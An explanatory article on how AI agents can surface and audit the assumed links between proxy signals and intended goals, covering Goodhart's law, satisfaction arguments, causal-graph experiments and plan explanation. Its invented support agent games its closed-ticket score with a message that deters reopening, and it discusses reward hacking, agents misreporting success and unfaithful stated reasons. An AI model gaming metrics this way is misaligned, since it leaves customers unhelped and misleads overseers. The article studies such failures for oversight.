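# How AI agents can expose the assumed links between the signals they act on and the goals they are meant to serve

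## What an assumed link is and what auditing one requires

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or filling in forms, and chooses its next step based on the results. An agent cannot observe much of what people want from it. A coding agent can observe that the tests pass, but it has to guess whether the software does what the customer needs. A support agent can observe that a customer has stopped writing, which might mean the customer is happy or has given up.

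A proxy is an observable signal that an agent acts on in place of the intended goal. The intended goal is what the overseers (the people or AI systems responsible for checking the agent's work) want to be true in the world. The assumed link is the assumption, often unwritten, that the proxy causes the goal, results from it or tracks it in some other way. Auditing the link means recording it where somebody other than the agent can check it, and then checking it.

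The intended goal includes things the overseers never said. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) formalizes this by treating a task as a fixed list of requirements, all of which a result must meet to succeed. The user starts with a partial and possibly mistaken idea of that list, and the first instruction conveys only that idea. The difference between the full list and what the instruction conveys is the "specification gap". Because of it, an agent can follow its instruction exactly and still fail the task.

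### A support agent and its closed tickets

In an invented example, a company judges its support agent by the share of tickets that customers do not reopen. Someone reviews 1,000 past tickets and phones the customers. Of the 800 tickets that stayed closed, the agent had solved the customer's problem in 720, or 90%. It had solved none of the 200 that were reopened. On that evidence, a ticket that stays closed is a decent proxy for a solved problem.

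Then the agent learns to end conversations with a message that discourages reopening, such as a warning that reopened tickets go to the back of the queue. Of the next 1,000 tickets, 950 stay closed. The agent has solved 570 of those 950, or 60%, and, as before, none of the 50 that were reopened.

| | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets that stayed closed | 800 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
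| Solved, among those that stayed closed | 720 (90%) | 570 (60%) |
| Stayed closed, among the unsolved | 80 of 280 (29%) | 380 of 430 (88%) |

The score rose by 15 points while the agent solved 150 fewer problems. If the message had only kept dissatisfied customers quiet, the agent would still have solved 720 out of 950, or 76%. The rest of the fall, to 60%, comes from problems the agent used to solve and now doesn't, because sending the message is an easier way to get a ticket closed.

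A causal graph makes the mistake visible. It is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that changing one directly changes another. The agent (or whoever chose its score) assumed the first of these graphs, and the second is the true one:

```
Assumed:   action ---> solved ---> not reopened

True:      action ---> solved ---> not reopened
              |                         ^
              +-------------------------+
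```

In the assumed graph, the agent can affect reopening only by solving the problem. The graph is missing a direct arrow from the action to "not reopened", and the message affects reopening through that arrow.

A careful analyst could not have found that arrow in the old tickets, because the agent had never sent such a message. Both graphs fit the first column of the table equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The 80 unsolved tickets that stayed closed were a hint that customers sometimes go quiet for other reasons. But those customers may have given up on their own, and the tickets don't show whether the agent could have caused that.

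The company needed an intervention, which means setting a variable by action instead of observing its value. Suppose it had removed the reopen button. All 1,000 of the old tickets would have stayed closed, and the agent would still have solved 720 of them. So the chance that a problem was solved was 90% if someone *observed* that its ticket was closed, but 72% if someone *made* the ticket stay closed, the same as for any ticket. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the general point that correlations alone cannot settle questions about interventions. The company could have exposed the arrow by sending the message on a random half of tickets, changing nothing else, and phoning the customers. Under the assumed graph, 29% of unsolved tickets should stay closed with or without the message, but the share would have jumped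 among tickets that received it.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Researchers usually split the law into four mechanisms, and two of them appear in the tickets. The first, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as regressional, occurs because the proxy and the goal were never perfectly correlated, so a high score overstates the goal somewhat. The company could have corrected for this, because it knew that 10% of closed tickets left a problem unsolved. It would then have expected 855 solved problems from 950 closed tickets, but only 570 were solved. The shortfall from 855 to 570 comes from the causal mechanism, in which, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, intervening on the proxy may fail to affect the goal.

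Tracking the correlation between "closed" and "solved" would not have been enough either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, G = M + ξ. For the ticket rates, this gives 0.72 = 0.80 − 0.08 before the message and 0.57 = 0.95 − 0.38 after it. The paper treats correlation between M and G as only a first check, because what matters is how G itself changes as the agent pushes M up. In the example, the correlation across tickets drops from about 0.80 to about 0.26 but stays positive. A team that checked only whether closed tickets were more likely to be solved would have found that they were, both before and after the message, even though the share of tickets solved fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

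*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) names the two routes. When people change their behaviour in response to a scoring rule, the change is called improvement if it raises what the rule is meant to predict, and gaming if it raises only the prediction. Fixing the customer's problem is improvement and the message is gaming, but both get the same score. The same problem occurs in systems that learn from human ratings, where Ward, Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to analyse reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward or test by means that do not serve the intended goal. A person has to read a summary before rating it, so the system can affect the rating through what the reader finds credible, and a credible summary can leave out the key points.

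### The older form: an argument with its assumptions written down

Software engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Requirements engineering is the part of their field that works out what a system is for. Its central idea for this problem is the satisfaction argument, which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed in the 1990s. Zave traces the mature framework to their January 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering".

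Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts from the observation that requirements are about the world and never about the machine. A customer wants the lift to arrive at the floor. The machine can't touch that directly: it can switch a motor on and read a sensor. So there are three kinds of statement. The requirement R is what should become true in the world. The specification S is what the machine must do at the points where it meets the world. The environment assertions E describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does, for instance that the car rises when the motor runs with its polarity set upwards. The argument is then

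E, S ⊢ R

which reads: from E and S together, one can deduce R. Jackson insists that this is a deduction from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. That is a demanding condition, and it is the useful part. If the step from "the machine did its job" to "the customer got what they wanted" needs any fact that is not on the page, the argument is incomplete.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides, work through an aircraft that overran a runway because its software refused the pilot reverse thrust:

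- Requirement: the aircraft can engage reverse thrust if and only if it is moving on the runway.
- First assumption: it is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- Second assumption: the sensor detects pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- Specification: the system allows reverse thrust if and only if the sensor detects pulses.

The deduction is valid. The software met its specification. But the runway was wet and the aircraft was hydroplaning, so it was moving while its wheels were not turning, and the first assumption was false. "Wheels turning" was a proxy for "moving", and the false assumption was the assumed link. (The logic is that of the Airbus A320; van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, is careful to say only that a landing incident at Warsaw *might* have resulted from it.)

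The ticket example has the same structure. The requirement is that the customer's problem is solved, the specification is that the agent handles tickets so that they stay closed, and the assumption linking them is that a ticket stays closed if and only if the problem is solved. Every solved ticket did stay closed throughout, but the assumption that every ticket that stayed closed was solved was slightly inaccurate at first and became very inaccurate later.

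The agent's case is worse because the agent itself broke the assumption about the tickets by acting on it, whereas rain broke the assumption about the wheels. Jackson anticipated this problem in general terms. He says that environment assertions have to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and he names human habits among the things that are hard to predict. Machine learning researchers call a related effect performativity, in which a deployed model changes the data its developers use to judge it, as Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Validating a link on last year's tickets therefore shows only that it held before this agent was deployed.

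Obstacle analysis, a method van Lamsweerde describes, is a way to find weak assumptions before they cause failures. The analyst negates an assumption and works backwards to whatever could make the negation true. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. The negation is that the motor speeds up when the driver doesn't want to set off. Starting the air conditioning causes this, and is very likely on a hot day. For the tickets, the negation is that a ticket stays closed although the problem is unsolved. The customer might have given up, phoned instead, or not known that reopening was possible. The agent might also have put them off, which is the only one of these causes that becomes more common as the agent tries harder to raise its score.

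When the argument fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen knowledge of the world, or weaken the requirement. The company could forbid messages about reopening, have an automatic follow-up ask every customer whether the problem is gone, or accept customer silence as its goal.

All of this assumes that an engineer writes E down before anyone builds the machine, which may not happen with an AI agent. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) applies the satisfaction argument to agents built on language models and points out that requests like "prepare for a business trip" are incomplete when they arrive and that agents fill the gaps with guesses. A common guess is that "execution equals success", so an agent reports a booking as made because the booking system accepted the call. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding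 Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) build on the same argument to define specification satisficing, in which a coding agent chooses an option that doesn't meet a requirement over one that does, on grounds the agent finds acceptable. In both cases the agent supplies part of E itself while it works, and the overseer never sees that part unless something makes the agent write it down.

### What a checkable statement looks like

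For the support agent, a statement that an overseer could audit might run like this:

- Signal: the customer does not reopen the ticket within 14 days.
- Goal: the customer's problem is solved.
- Why the signal should track the goal: a customer who still has the problem will come back. In the last 1,000 tickets, the agent had solved 90% of those that stayed closed.
- What would break the link: anything that keeps a customer with an unsolved problem from coming back, including anything the agent itself writes.
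- How to check: each week, phone 50 customers at random from those whose tickets stayed closed. If fewer than 40 report a solved problem, stop relying on the signal.

A sample of 50 is enough because the failure is large. If the true rate is still 90%, fewer than 40 of the 50 will report a solved problem in only about one week in a hundred. If the rate has dropped to 60%, 40 or more will report one in only about two weeks in a thousand. The phone call also has to bypass the agent, because the agent would word any survey at the bottom of its closing message.

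Ordinary logs do not contain any of this. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. They also prove that if a rule needs a field the record lacks, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. An auditor could read a thousand entries in the support agent's log, each showing a message sent and a ticket closed, without learning that the agent took silence for success.

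Auditing a link takes more than writing the reason down. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes three degrees to which a reason is open to examination. A legible reason is one a third party can read, such as "I treat a ticket that stays closed as solved." A contestable reason also states what would overturn it, so that a third party can challenge it. Adding "unless something other than a fix is keeping customers away" makes the ticket example contestable. A verifiable reason is one that someone can check against what the agent actually does.

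Whether reasons can be verified also depends on who is reading them. Lumbroso had AI systems build a whole mobile app in a programming language he did not need to read. He could verify the reasons that concerned the app's purpose by testing whether a person could do what the app was for. He could read and contest the reasons behind the implementation, but only someone else could have verified them.

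Lumbroso proposes recording, with every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have gone the other way. In one of his own software projects, a draft decision record recommended switching off an option. A collaborator checked the premise against the code and found that the option had been off since 2022, and both the mistake and the correction are now in the record. A vaguer recommendation would have given the collaborator nothing to look up. But people (and models) are apparently bad at writing such conditions. When Lumbroso audited ten from live use, all ten described what it would take to reverse the decision, and none gave a reason to reverse it.

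A stated condition may also have had no effect on the choice, so Lumbroso proposes a test. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether the choice would flip under some change to the task. The same model then starts afresh from the original brief, once with the change and once without, and never sees the record. Suppose the support agent's record says the closing message is there to save customers time, and the brief is changed so that only fixes confirmed by phone count towards the score. If the stated reason is the real one, the agent should keep the message. If the agent drops it, the reopening count was probably what mattered, though an unstable model could produce the same result. The paper is a position paper and reports no results from the test. A pass would show only that the record predicts the agent's choices, and re-running the agent cannot establish whether closed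 tickets mean solved problems.

### Four questions

An overseer can therefore ask four things about any agent that acts on a proxy:

1. Does the agent state the link?
2. Is the statement faithful, meaning that it matches what in fact produced the behaviour?
3. Is the link true?
4. If the link is false, does an overseer notice?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The support agent could write out the five-line statement above and still send its discouraging message for reasons the statement does not mention. The link would then be stated, but the statement would be unfaithful. Researchers look for such cases by, for example, planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. The agent could also faithfully state a link that is false. That statement would still be quite useful, because the overseer would know which fact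 about the world to test.

The question about the overseer matters because even a clear explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Accepting a wrong AI output is called overreliance. A fluent explanation of why closed tickets mean solved problems could well increase it, particularly in a manager who has just watched the score rise from 80% to 95%.

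## Agents that draw a causal graph and test it by experiment

An experiment would have exposed the missing arrow in the support company's graph, but someone would have had to think of running it. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes an agent that runs such experiments routinely. The agent, also called ADAM, plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. It starts without a list of what each action needs or produces, learns this by trial, and records the results as a causal graph that a person can read. Its scores are out of date because its language model was GPT-4-turbo, but the method, in which a language model proposes arrows and experiments determine which ones are kept, is still in use.

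### One arrow from proposal to verdict

Yu and Lu give ADAM each action as a letter instead of a name such as "craft planks". To learn what an action does, ADAM starts a fresh copy of the game holding every item it has seen so far, performs the action once, and records which items it lost and gained. It repeats this several times and passes the records to the language model, which proposes a set of cause items and a set of effect items.

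In Yu and Lu's worked example, the model proposes two causes for planks, a log and a crafting table (a workbench that some recipes need). Only the log is correct. The mistake can be traced to the prompt, which includes a solved example about a different item. One line of that example states roughly that crafting also requires a table, and the model repeats it almost word for word.

ADAM then tests the proposal:

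1. It starts with a log and a crafting table and performs the action. If planks never appeared, the proposal would be missing something and the model would have to try again. Planks appear.
2. It starts with only the crafting table. Planks never appear, however often it tries, so ADAM keeps the arrow from log to planks.
3. It starts with only the log. Planks appear, so ADAM deletes the arrow from crafting table to planks.

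ADAM deletes an item's arrow if the action succeeds even once without that item, and keeps the arrow only if every attempt fails. This suits a game in which actions sometimes fail by chance. If an action fails by chance 30% of the time, five such failures in a row, which would leave a false arrow in place, happen about once in 400 tests. But the rule recognises only indispensable items. If the model listed two fuels and either would heat the furnace, the furnace would still heat with either one removed, so ADAM would delete both arrows.

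Removing items also cannot add an arrow that the model never proposed. Only the check in step 1 can reveal an omission, and only if the omission makes the action fail. The results therefore depend heavily on the model's proposals. With GPT-4-turbo, ADAM reached the right result in all 35 cases. With a small Llama 2 model that Yu and Lu had trained on the game's recipes, ADAM did so in 5 of 35, and in none after they changed the recipes.

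### How accurate the graphs were

Yu and Lu count the arrows that are missing, superfluous or reversed compared with the true graph. An empty graph scores 32, and ADAM's graphs scored 2, give or take 2, which they reasonably call nearly perfect. Two general-purpose agents without built-in experiments, Reflexion and AutoGPT, scored 24. When Yu and Lu gave them two other techniques from ADAM, considering one action at a time and ruling out causes that come after their effects, both agents' scores fell to 4. ADAM without those two techniques scored 19. Most of the improvement therefore came from the two techniques, which break the problem into smaller parts. The experiments lowered the error from about 4 to about 2, and the spreads of those scores overlap.

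The experiments probably mattered more when the model's background knowledge was wrong. Yu and Lu changed the game's recipes so that what the model had read about Minecraft no longer applied. ADAM still obtained a diamond in two of three attempts, and none of the rival agents got as far as an iron tool. Three attempts is a small sample, but this result is the most relevant to assumed links, because an assumption the agents held had stopped being true, and the agent that tested it did best.

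In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a later Minecraft system that also uses a causal graph, but its team of agents updates the graph from the recorded events of two-minute matches against another team.

### Graphs drawn from text

Outside a game, an agent's first graph would usually come from documents and its language model's existing knowledge. Some projects build such a graph without testing it by experiment. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) presents DEMOCRITUS, a system that collects thousands of causal statements from a language model and joins them into large graphs. The approach relies on the model already being able to express causal relations. Even fairly reliable statements can still form an unreliable chain when joined. If each link has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of five has only a 59% chance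 of being entirely right.

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, looked at where such statements go wrong. They had language models write about 2,500 short stories around known causal chains, then asked whether one event in a story caused another. People who read a sample of the stories recovered the right chain 98% of the time. The models they tested, mainly GPT-4o, took two shortcuts:

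- They treated the earlier-mentioned event as the cause. One story opens with a charity fundraiser, made possible by a wine tasting, which in turn followed from an art exhibition. Stories told backwards like this produced many more errors than stories told in causal order.
- They answered from general knowledge when the story contradicted it. On stories built from real sentences, accuracy was 90.9% when the story agreed with what the model already believed and 52.1% when it didn't. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the lower figure only to 57.6%.

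Yamin and colleagues then had the model extract the whole causal graph from the story, and read the answers off the graph without consulting the model again. Accuracy on the contradictory stories rose to 93.2%, and backwards stories became about as easy as forwards ones. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the model its own graph and a backwards story and asked the question again.

The model could draw a correct causal graph and then give answers that contradicted it. An overseer who approved the graph would have approved one the model wasn't using. The remedy in this case is to have a simple program read answers off the graph, so that the answers come from what the overseer approved.

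A graph can still help when the model also sees the original text. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had a newer model, Qwen3-32B, build a graph before answering questions from Corr2Cause, a benchmark that lists correlations between variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. The model saw both the graph and the text when it answered, and its F1 score rose from 32.7 to 48.3. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true positives found.) The graph probably still helped here because Corr2Cause has no plot or familiar facts for the model to fall back on. Even so, precision was only 38%, and overall accuracy stayed at 78%, slightly below what a program that always answered "no" would get.

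### Who should decide whether an arrow exists

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model may guide the search for a causal graph but should never determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They say data and statistical tests should determine both.

Part of their case is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model computes each variable from its direct causes alone. Suppose rain made the ground wet and people therefore walked carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help predict how people walked, but a language model takes the rain into account anyway. This argument seems weak because, as Wu and colleagues themselves note, any sequence can be broken down word by word. Predicting in word order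 therefore doesn't prevent a model from ending up with the right graph, any more than writing from left to right prevents a person from doing so.

Their evidence about inflated results is more persuasive. They tested GPT-4 on 14 small standard datasets, using either prompts edited by hand to state the causal facts clearly or rougher text from sources such as Wikipedia. They then applied a statistical score meant to filter out the model's wrong claims, but with the rougher text, most of the errors remained. A published success may show only that a model can repeat a causal fact from its prompt, which is of little use for a link nobody has examined.

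ADAM comes close to following this rule, since experiments determine whether each arrow the model proposes is kept. But the search method that Wu and colleagues recommend lets the model exclude pairs of variables it considers unlikely to be linked before the search begins, which in effect decides that those arrows don't exist. A model shouldn't be trusted with that decision when the aim is to find assumed links, because the support company's trouble came from an arrow that nobody had drawn.

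Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, also use a separate program, rather than the model, to judge between causal graphs. They prove that a model trained or prompted in the usual ways cannot reliably distinguish two graphs whose observational data look almost the same, provided that training changes the model's internal features very little. In their system, the model lists candidate graphs and answers narrow questions such as "would B change if someone set A?" The program then uses each answer to update the probability of every graph by Bayes' rule. If the model answers wrongly 20% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds of a graph that predicted it, relative to one that didn't, by four (0.8 divided by 0.2).

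The program leaves a useful record of which answers decided the result, but nobody actually sets A, and the same language model supplies the outcome of the imagined experiment. Roy and Parbhoo illustrate the problem with a chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C. Both imply the same pattern of correlations, so a model that has only the correlations cannot be used to determine whether setting A would change C. A real experiment could show this. Their large benchmark doesn't settle the question either, because the correct answer to every item in it is "no".

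### What newer models do when they can experiment

Two benchmarks from 2026 let newer models choose interventions and carry them out in simulation. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is set in a laboratory of made-up crystals whose properties influence one another through hidden equations. The agent sees some earlier measurements, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and has to predict the resonance frequency of another. At every step it fills in a fixed form with its data so far, its current graph and equation, and the experiment it plans next. A program can read the form, so an overseer has a record of what the agent assumed at each step.

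In a six-variable problem, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it could only study old measurements, but the arrows in its causal graph had an F1 score of 0.47. When it could also experiment, its predictions were correct 80% of the time and the F1 score rose to 0.80. An overseer who judged the agent by its predictions would have picked the version with the worse graph. Predicting one property well requires only a good equation for that property, so errors elsewhere in the graph do no harm until somebody uses it for something else.

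Yang and colleagues also found that agents stopped early, leaving about half of their experiments unused in both successful and failed runs. The failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted measurements the agent had already recorded. Having the agent check its hypothesis against its records before answering raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%. Because the form contains both the hypothesis and the data, an overseer could run that check without the agent's help.

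Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, compared language models with PC, a standard algorithm that uses statistical tests to find which variables are directly connected. For the version with interventions, they added a simple rule of changing the variable with the most undecided arrows and checking which of its neighbours move. They tested the models and PC on the same 48 small problems, and the table gives F1 scores that count an arrow as correct only if it points the right way.

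| | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

Interventions tripled the algorithm's score but did not improve the language models' scores. Sonnet did somewhat worse with them, possibly because it revised arrows it had got right from the old data. When the algorithm could intervene, 67% of the arrows it drew were correct, though it found only a third of the true ones. Only 35% of Sonnet's arrows were correct, the same share as for a program that drew arrows at random.

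That random program scored 23.6% overall, ahead of GPT-5.4, partly because the test graphs contain so many arrows that guesses often match one. Deb and colleagues therefore present their results as a calibration of the benchmark. They also used only 15 to 50 observations per problem, and neither benchmark covers the strongest models available in late 2026. An overseer can learn from the two benchmarks that a fully drawn graph, confidently presented by a language model, may contain many arrows for which the model has no evidence, even when it had the means to check.

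### Whether a correct graph changes what an agent does

An accurate graph is more useful if the agent acts on it. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, released in October 2026, Song and Cai (2027) tested this by varying the agent's world model, which represents how actions change the world. The agents had to coordinate separate components, such as a payment service and a shipping service.

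Song and Cai start with a hidden common cause. Suppose an agent has often seen a payment update followed by a shipment, but a manager's approval triggers both. The agent will predict shipments very well as long as it only watches, but if it updates the payment itself, nothing will ship. Song and Cai prove that more observation cannot remove this error. In the simple linear case, the squared error is at least γ²‖Vμ‖², where γ is the strength of the hidden cause and Vμ is how far the intervention shifts that cause's contribution. In their simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the observational model's error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed at about 0.04.

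The results on real tasks were less clear. ALFWorld consists of text-based household tasks, and in τ-bench an agent handles retail and airline customers. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| World model | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Observational, from past sequences | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
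| Full method: discovered graph plus checks on actions | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

The full method performed best in every test. But on ALFWorld, supplying the true graph helped the agent complete only one more task out of 134 than it did with no world model. Besides using a graph, the full method checks each action's prerequisites, predicts its effects, holds back actions that conflict with the prediction, and compares the outcome with the prediction. These additional checks may explain much of the gain.

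In a separate τ-bench comparison, Song and Cai made the current goal more prominent in the prompt without changing the graphs. Success rose from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with a graph the system had discovered through interventions. As with the backwards stories, a correct graph in the agent's prompt is therefore weak evidence that the agent is acting on it.

These scores are also uncertain. Song and Cai give no confidence intervals and describe such results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. If each ALFWorld figure came from one pass through the 134 tasks, the full method's lead over the observational model would be about two standard errors, and its lead over using no world model about 1.3. Many of the retail scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests a sample of around 21 tasks. With that few, one task would change a score by almost five points.

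### Testing the link from a proxy to a goal

Experiments are unusually easy to run in Minecraft. ADAM can start a new game with any items it chooses, repeat an action as often as necessary and read the result from its inventory, and a failed attempt harms no one. An agent testing the link between a proxy and what people want rarely has any of these advantages, and the hardest one to replace is being able to read the result.

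A formula from Song and Cai makes the dependence explicit. Their system keeps an arrow once it has seen the expected response to an intervention. If the true graph has E arrows and the system makes N attempts to confirm each, the chance of missing at least one is at most

E · exp(−N · q · r)

where q is the chance that the intervention actually takes place and r is the chance that the system detects the response. With ten arrows, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, 18 attempts per arrow bring the chance below 1%. If the system detects only one response in a hundred, it needs about 1,400. If it cannot observe the response at all, r is zero and no number of attempts helps. (The formula also covers only missing arrows. If an unrelated response turns up by coincidence in 5% of attempts, 18 attempts would confirm a false arrow 60% of the time.)

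The support agent never observes whether a problem is solved. If it ran an ADAM-style test of its discouraging message and measured only ticket closures, it would find that the message keeps tickets closed and correctly add that arrow to its graph. The agent would have learned how to game its score from a sound experiment. But the arrow would now be in the graph, where an overseer might spot it.

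Testing the link itself also requires the phone calls. ADAM's procedure would be to remove the supposed cause and check whether the effect still occurs. Here that would mean deliberately leaving problems unsolved to see who complains. The company can avoid this by phoning customers whose problems the agent failed to solve in its normal work. ADAM's rule would still give a useless result, because it deletes the arrow if even one unsolved ticket stays closed. There were 80 such tickets before the message and 380 after it, so the rule would have rejected the link in both periods, although the signal was a decent guide before the message and a bad one after. An all-or-nothing rule suits a recipe, which either needs a log or doesn't, but a test of a proxy has to estimate how closely it tracks the goal.

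Such estimates cost money. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in solved problems from 72% to 57%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the company would need to phone about 160 customers from each period. Counting closed tickets costs nothing, which is why the company used them as a score. The phone call also relies on an assumed link between what customers say and whether their problems are solved, because a customer may say that the problem is solved to end the conversation. Phone calls also cannot measure some goals, such as whether advice will turn out well in ten years.

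Yu and Lu suggest that anyone moving ADAM to a new setting should use the key elements related to the agent's objective as variables. For an audit, the variables have to include the goal, even if nobody can measure it yet. It would also help to label each arrow as tested by intervention, seen in past data, or assumed. Deb and colleagues already let an agent submit a connection without a direction when it cannot tell which way the influence runs. The support company could test its graph's arrow from "message sent" to "not reopened" in an afternoon, but the arrow from "solved" to "not reopened" would stay "assumed" until somebody made the calls.

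## A planner that shows where its model of the world differs from the overseer's

Even when a graph labels some of its arrows "assumed", the overseer must still work out which of them a particular plan depends on. Research on automated planning can help narrow this down. If the planning program and the overseer each have an explicit model of what actions do, software can compare the models and list the differences that make the plan look odd to the overseer.

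### Preconditions and effects

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Its model is usually written in a standard language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that PDDL splits the model into two files. The domain file describes the actions. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

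Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. In plain words, its "move" action looks like this:

```
move (from A to B)
   preconditions:  robot is at A, arm is tucked, torso is lowered
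   makes true:     robot is at B
   makes false:    robot is at A
```

The planner predicts the result of an action by taking the current state, removing the facts that the action makes false, and adding the facts that it makes true. A plan works if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. Actions can also have numerical costs, and a plan is optimal if no other working plan has a lower total cost.

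A classical planner uses only the information in these files, so an overseer who reads them sees the information that produced the plan. That was not true of the causal graphs that GPT-4o drew from stories. But the planner also assumes that any effect the files don't list never happens, and an assumption made by omission is harder to spot than a written one.

### The smallest correction that explains a plan

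The Fetch robot can topple if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised, and its "tuck" action tucks the arm and lowers the torso. Suppose an overseer who knows none of this asks the robot to carry a block across the room. She expects it to pick up the block, move and put the block down. The robot's plan has an extra step, a tuck before the move, which looks to her like wasted effort.

Chakraborti and colleagues give no action costs for this example, so suppose that picking up and putting down each cost 2, moving costs 5, and tucking the arm and lowering the torso each cost 1.

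| Overseer's model | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 10 | 9 (no tuck) |
| After adding "moving requires a tucked arm" | 10 | 10 (the robot's plan) |

One undisclosed precondition accounts for the odd step. Chakraborti and colleagues call the general task of finding such corrections model reconciliation. Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the overseer's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and it is infinite if the plan doesn't work in that model. C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan π\* is optimal in its own model, so C(π\*, M_R) = C\*(M_R). An explanation is a set of edits that turns M_H into an updated model M′, where each edit adds or removes one item to match M_R, and where the plan ends up closer to optimal than before:

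C(π\*, M′) − C\*(M′) < C(π\*, M_H) − C\*(M_H)

An explanation is complete if the left-hand side is zero, so the overseer's updated model contains no better plan. In the example, the gap falls from 1 to 0, so the single edit is complete. Listing every difference between the models is always complete, because it turns the overseer's model into the robot's, but the list can be long. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest complete one. The two models of Fetch differ in three places (moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking also lowers the torso), and the minimal explanation mentions only the first.

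Leaving out the other two can make the explanation fail later. If the overseer reads in a manual that moving requires a lowered torso, the robot's plan stops working in her model, because she still thinks tucking leaves the torso up. She would then expect a separate step to lower it, for a total cost of 11. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define monotonic explanations, which stay complete whatever else the overseer later learns about the robot's model. The shortest one here makes two edits to her model, adding that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

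To see how much a minimal explanation leaves out, the researchers randomly deleted preconditions and effects from copies of three standard planning models and used the altered copies as the overseer's models. When the models differed in ten places, the minimal explanation needed two or three edits in a block-stacking domain and one or two in a planetary rover domain. In a logistics domain with five differences, it needed four or all five. Finding these explanations can be slow. In one set of block-stacking problems, the longest search took 19 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

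Short explanations are easier to read, but the search selects edits that make the plan look optimal and gives no priority to doubtful assumptions. An overseer who hears only about the tucked arm doesn't learn that the torso also comes down, which would matter if something fragile were underneath.

The method also needs a copy of the overseer's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed one was available in PDDL. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that this copy is only what the agent believes the user has in mind, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still lists a known user model among the original method's assumptions. If the copy includes the tucked arm but the overseer doesn't know about it, the software will find nothing to explain.

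### Tests with people

A follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested such explanations in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot works inside a damaged building, and a commander outside has a map from before the disaster. The robot's and commander's models differ only in their maps, because rubble has changed which paths are open.

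In the first experiment, students played the robot and explained 12 plans each by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve students had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference. Another 10 also had to use as little information as they could, and most of them produced minimally complete explanations. Both groups were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many people in the first group added written remarks.

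In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander and saw 12 maps each. They decided whether the robot's plan was optimal or only workable. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, asking for an explanation deducted 5, and skipping a map carried no penalty. Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly chose correctly. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

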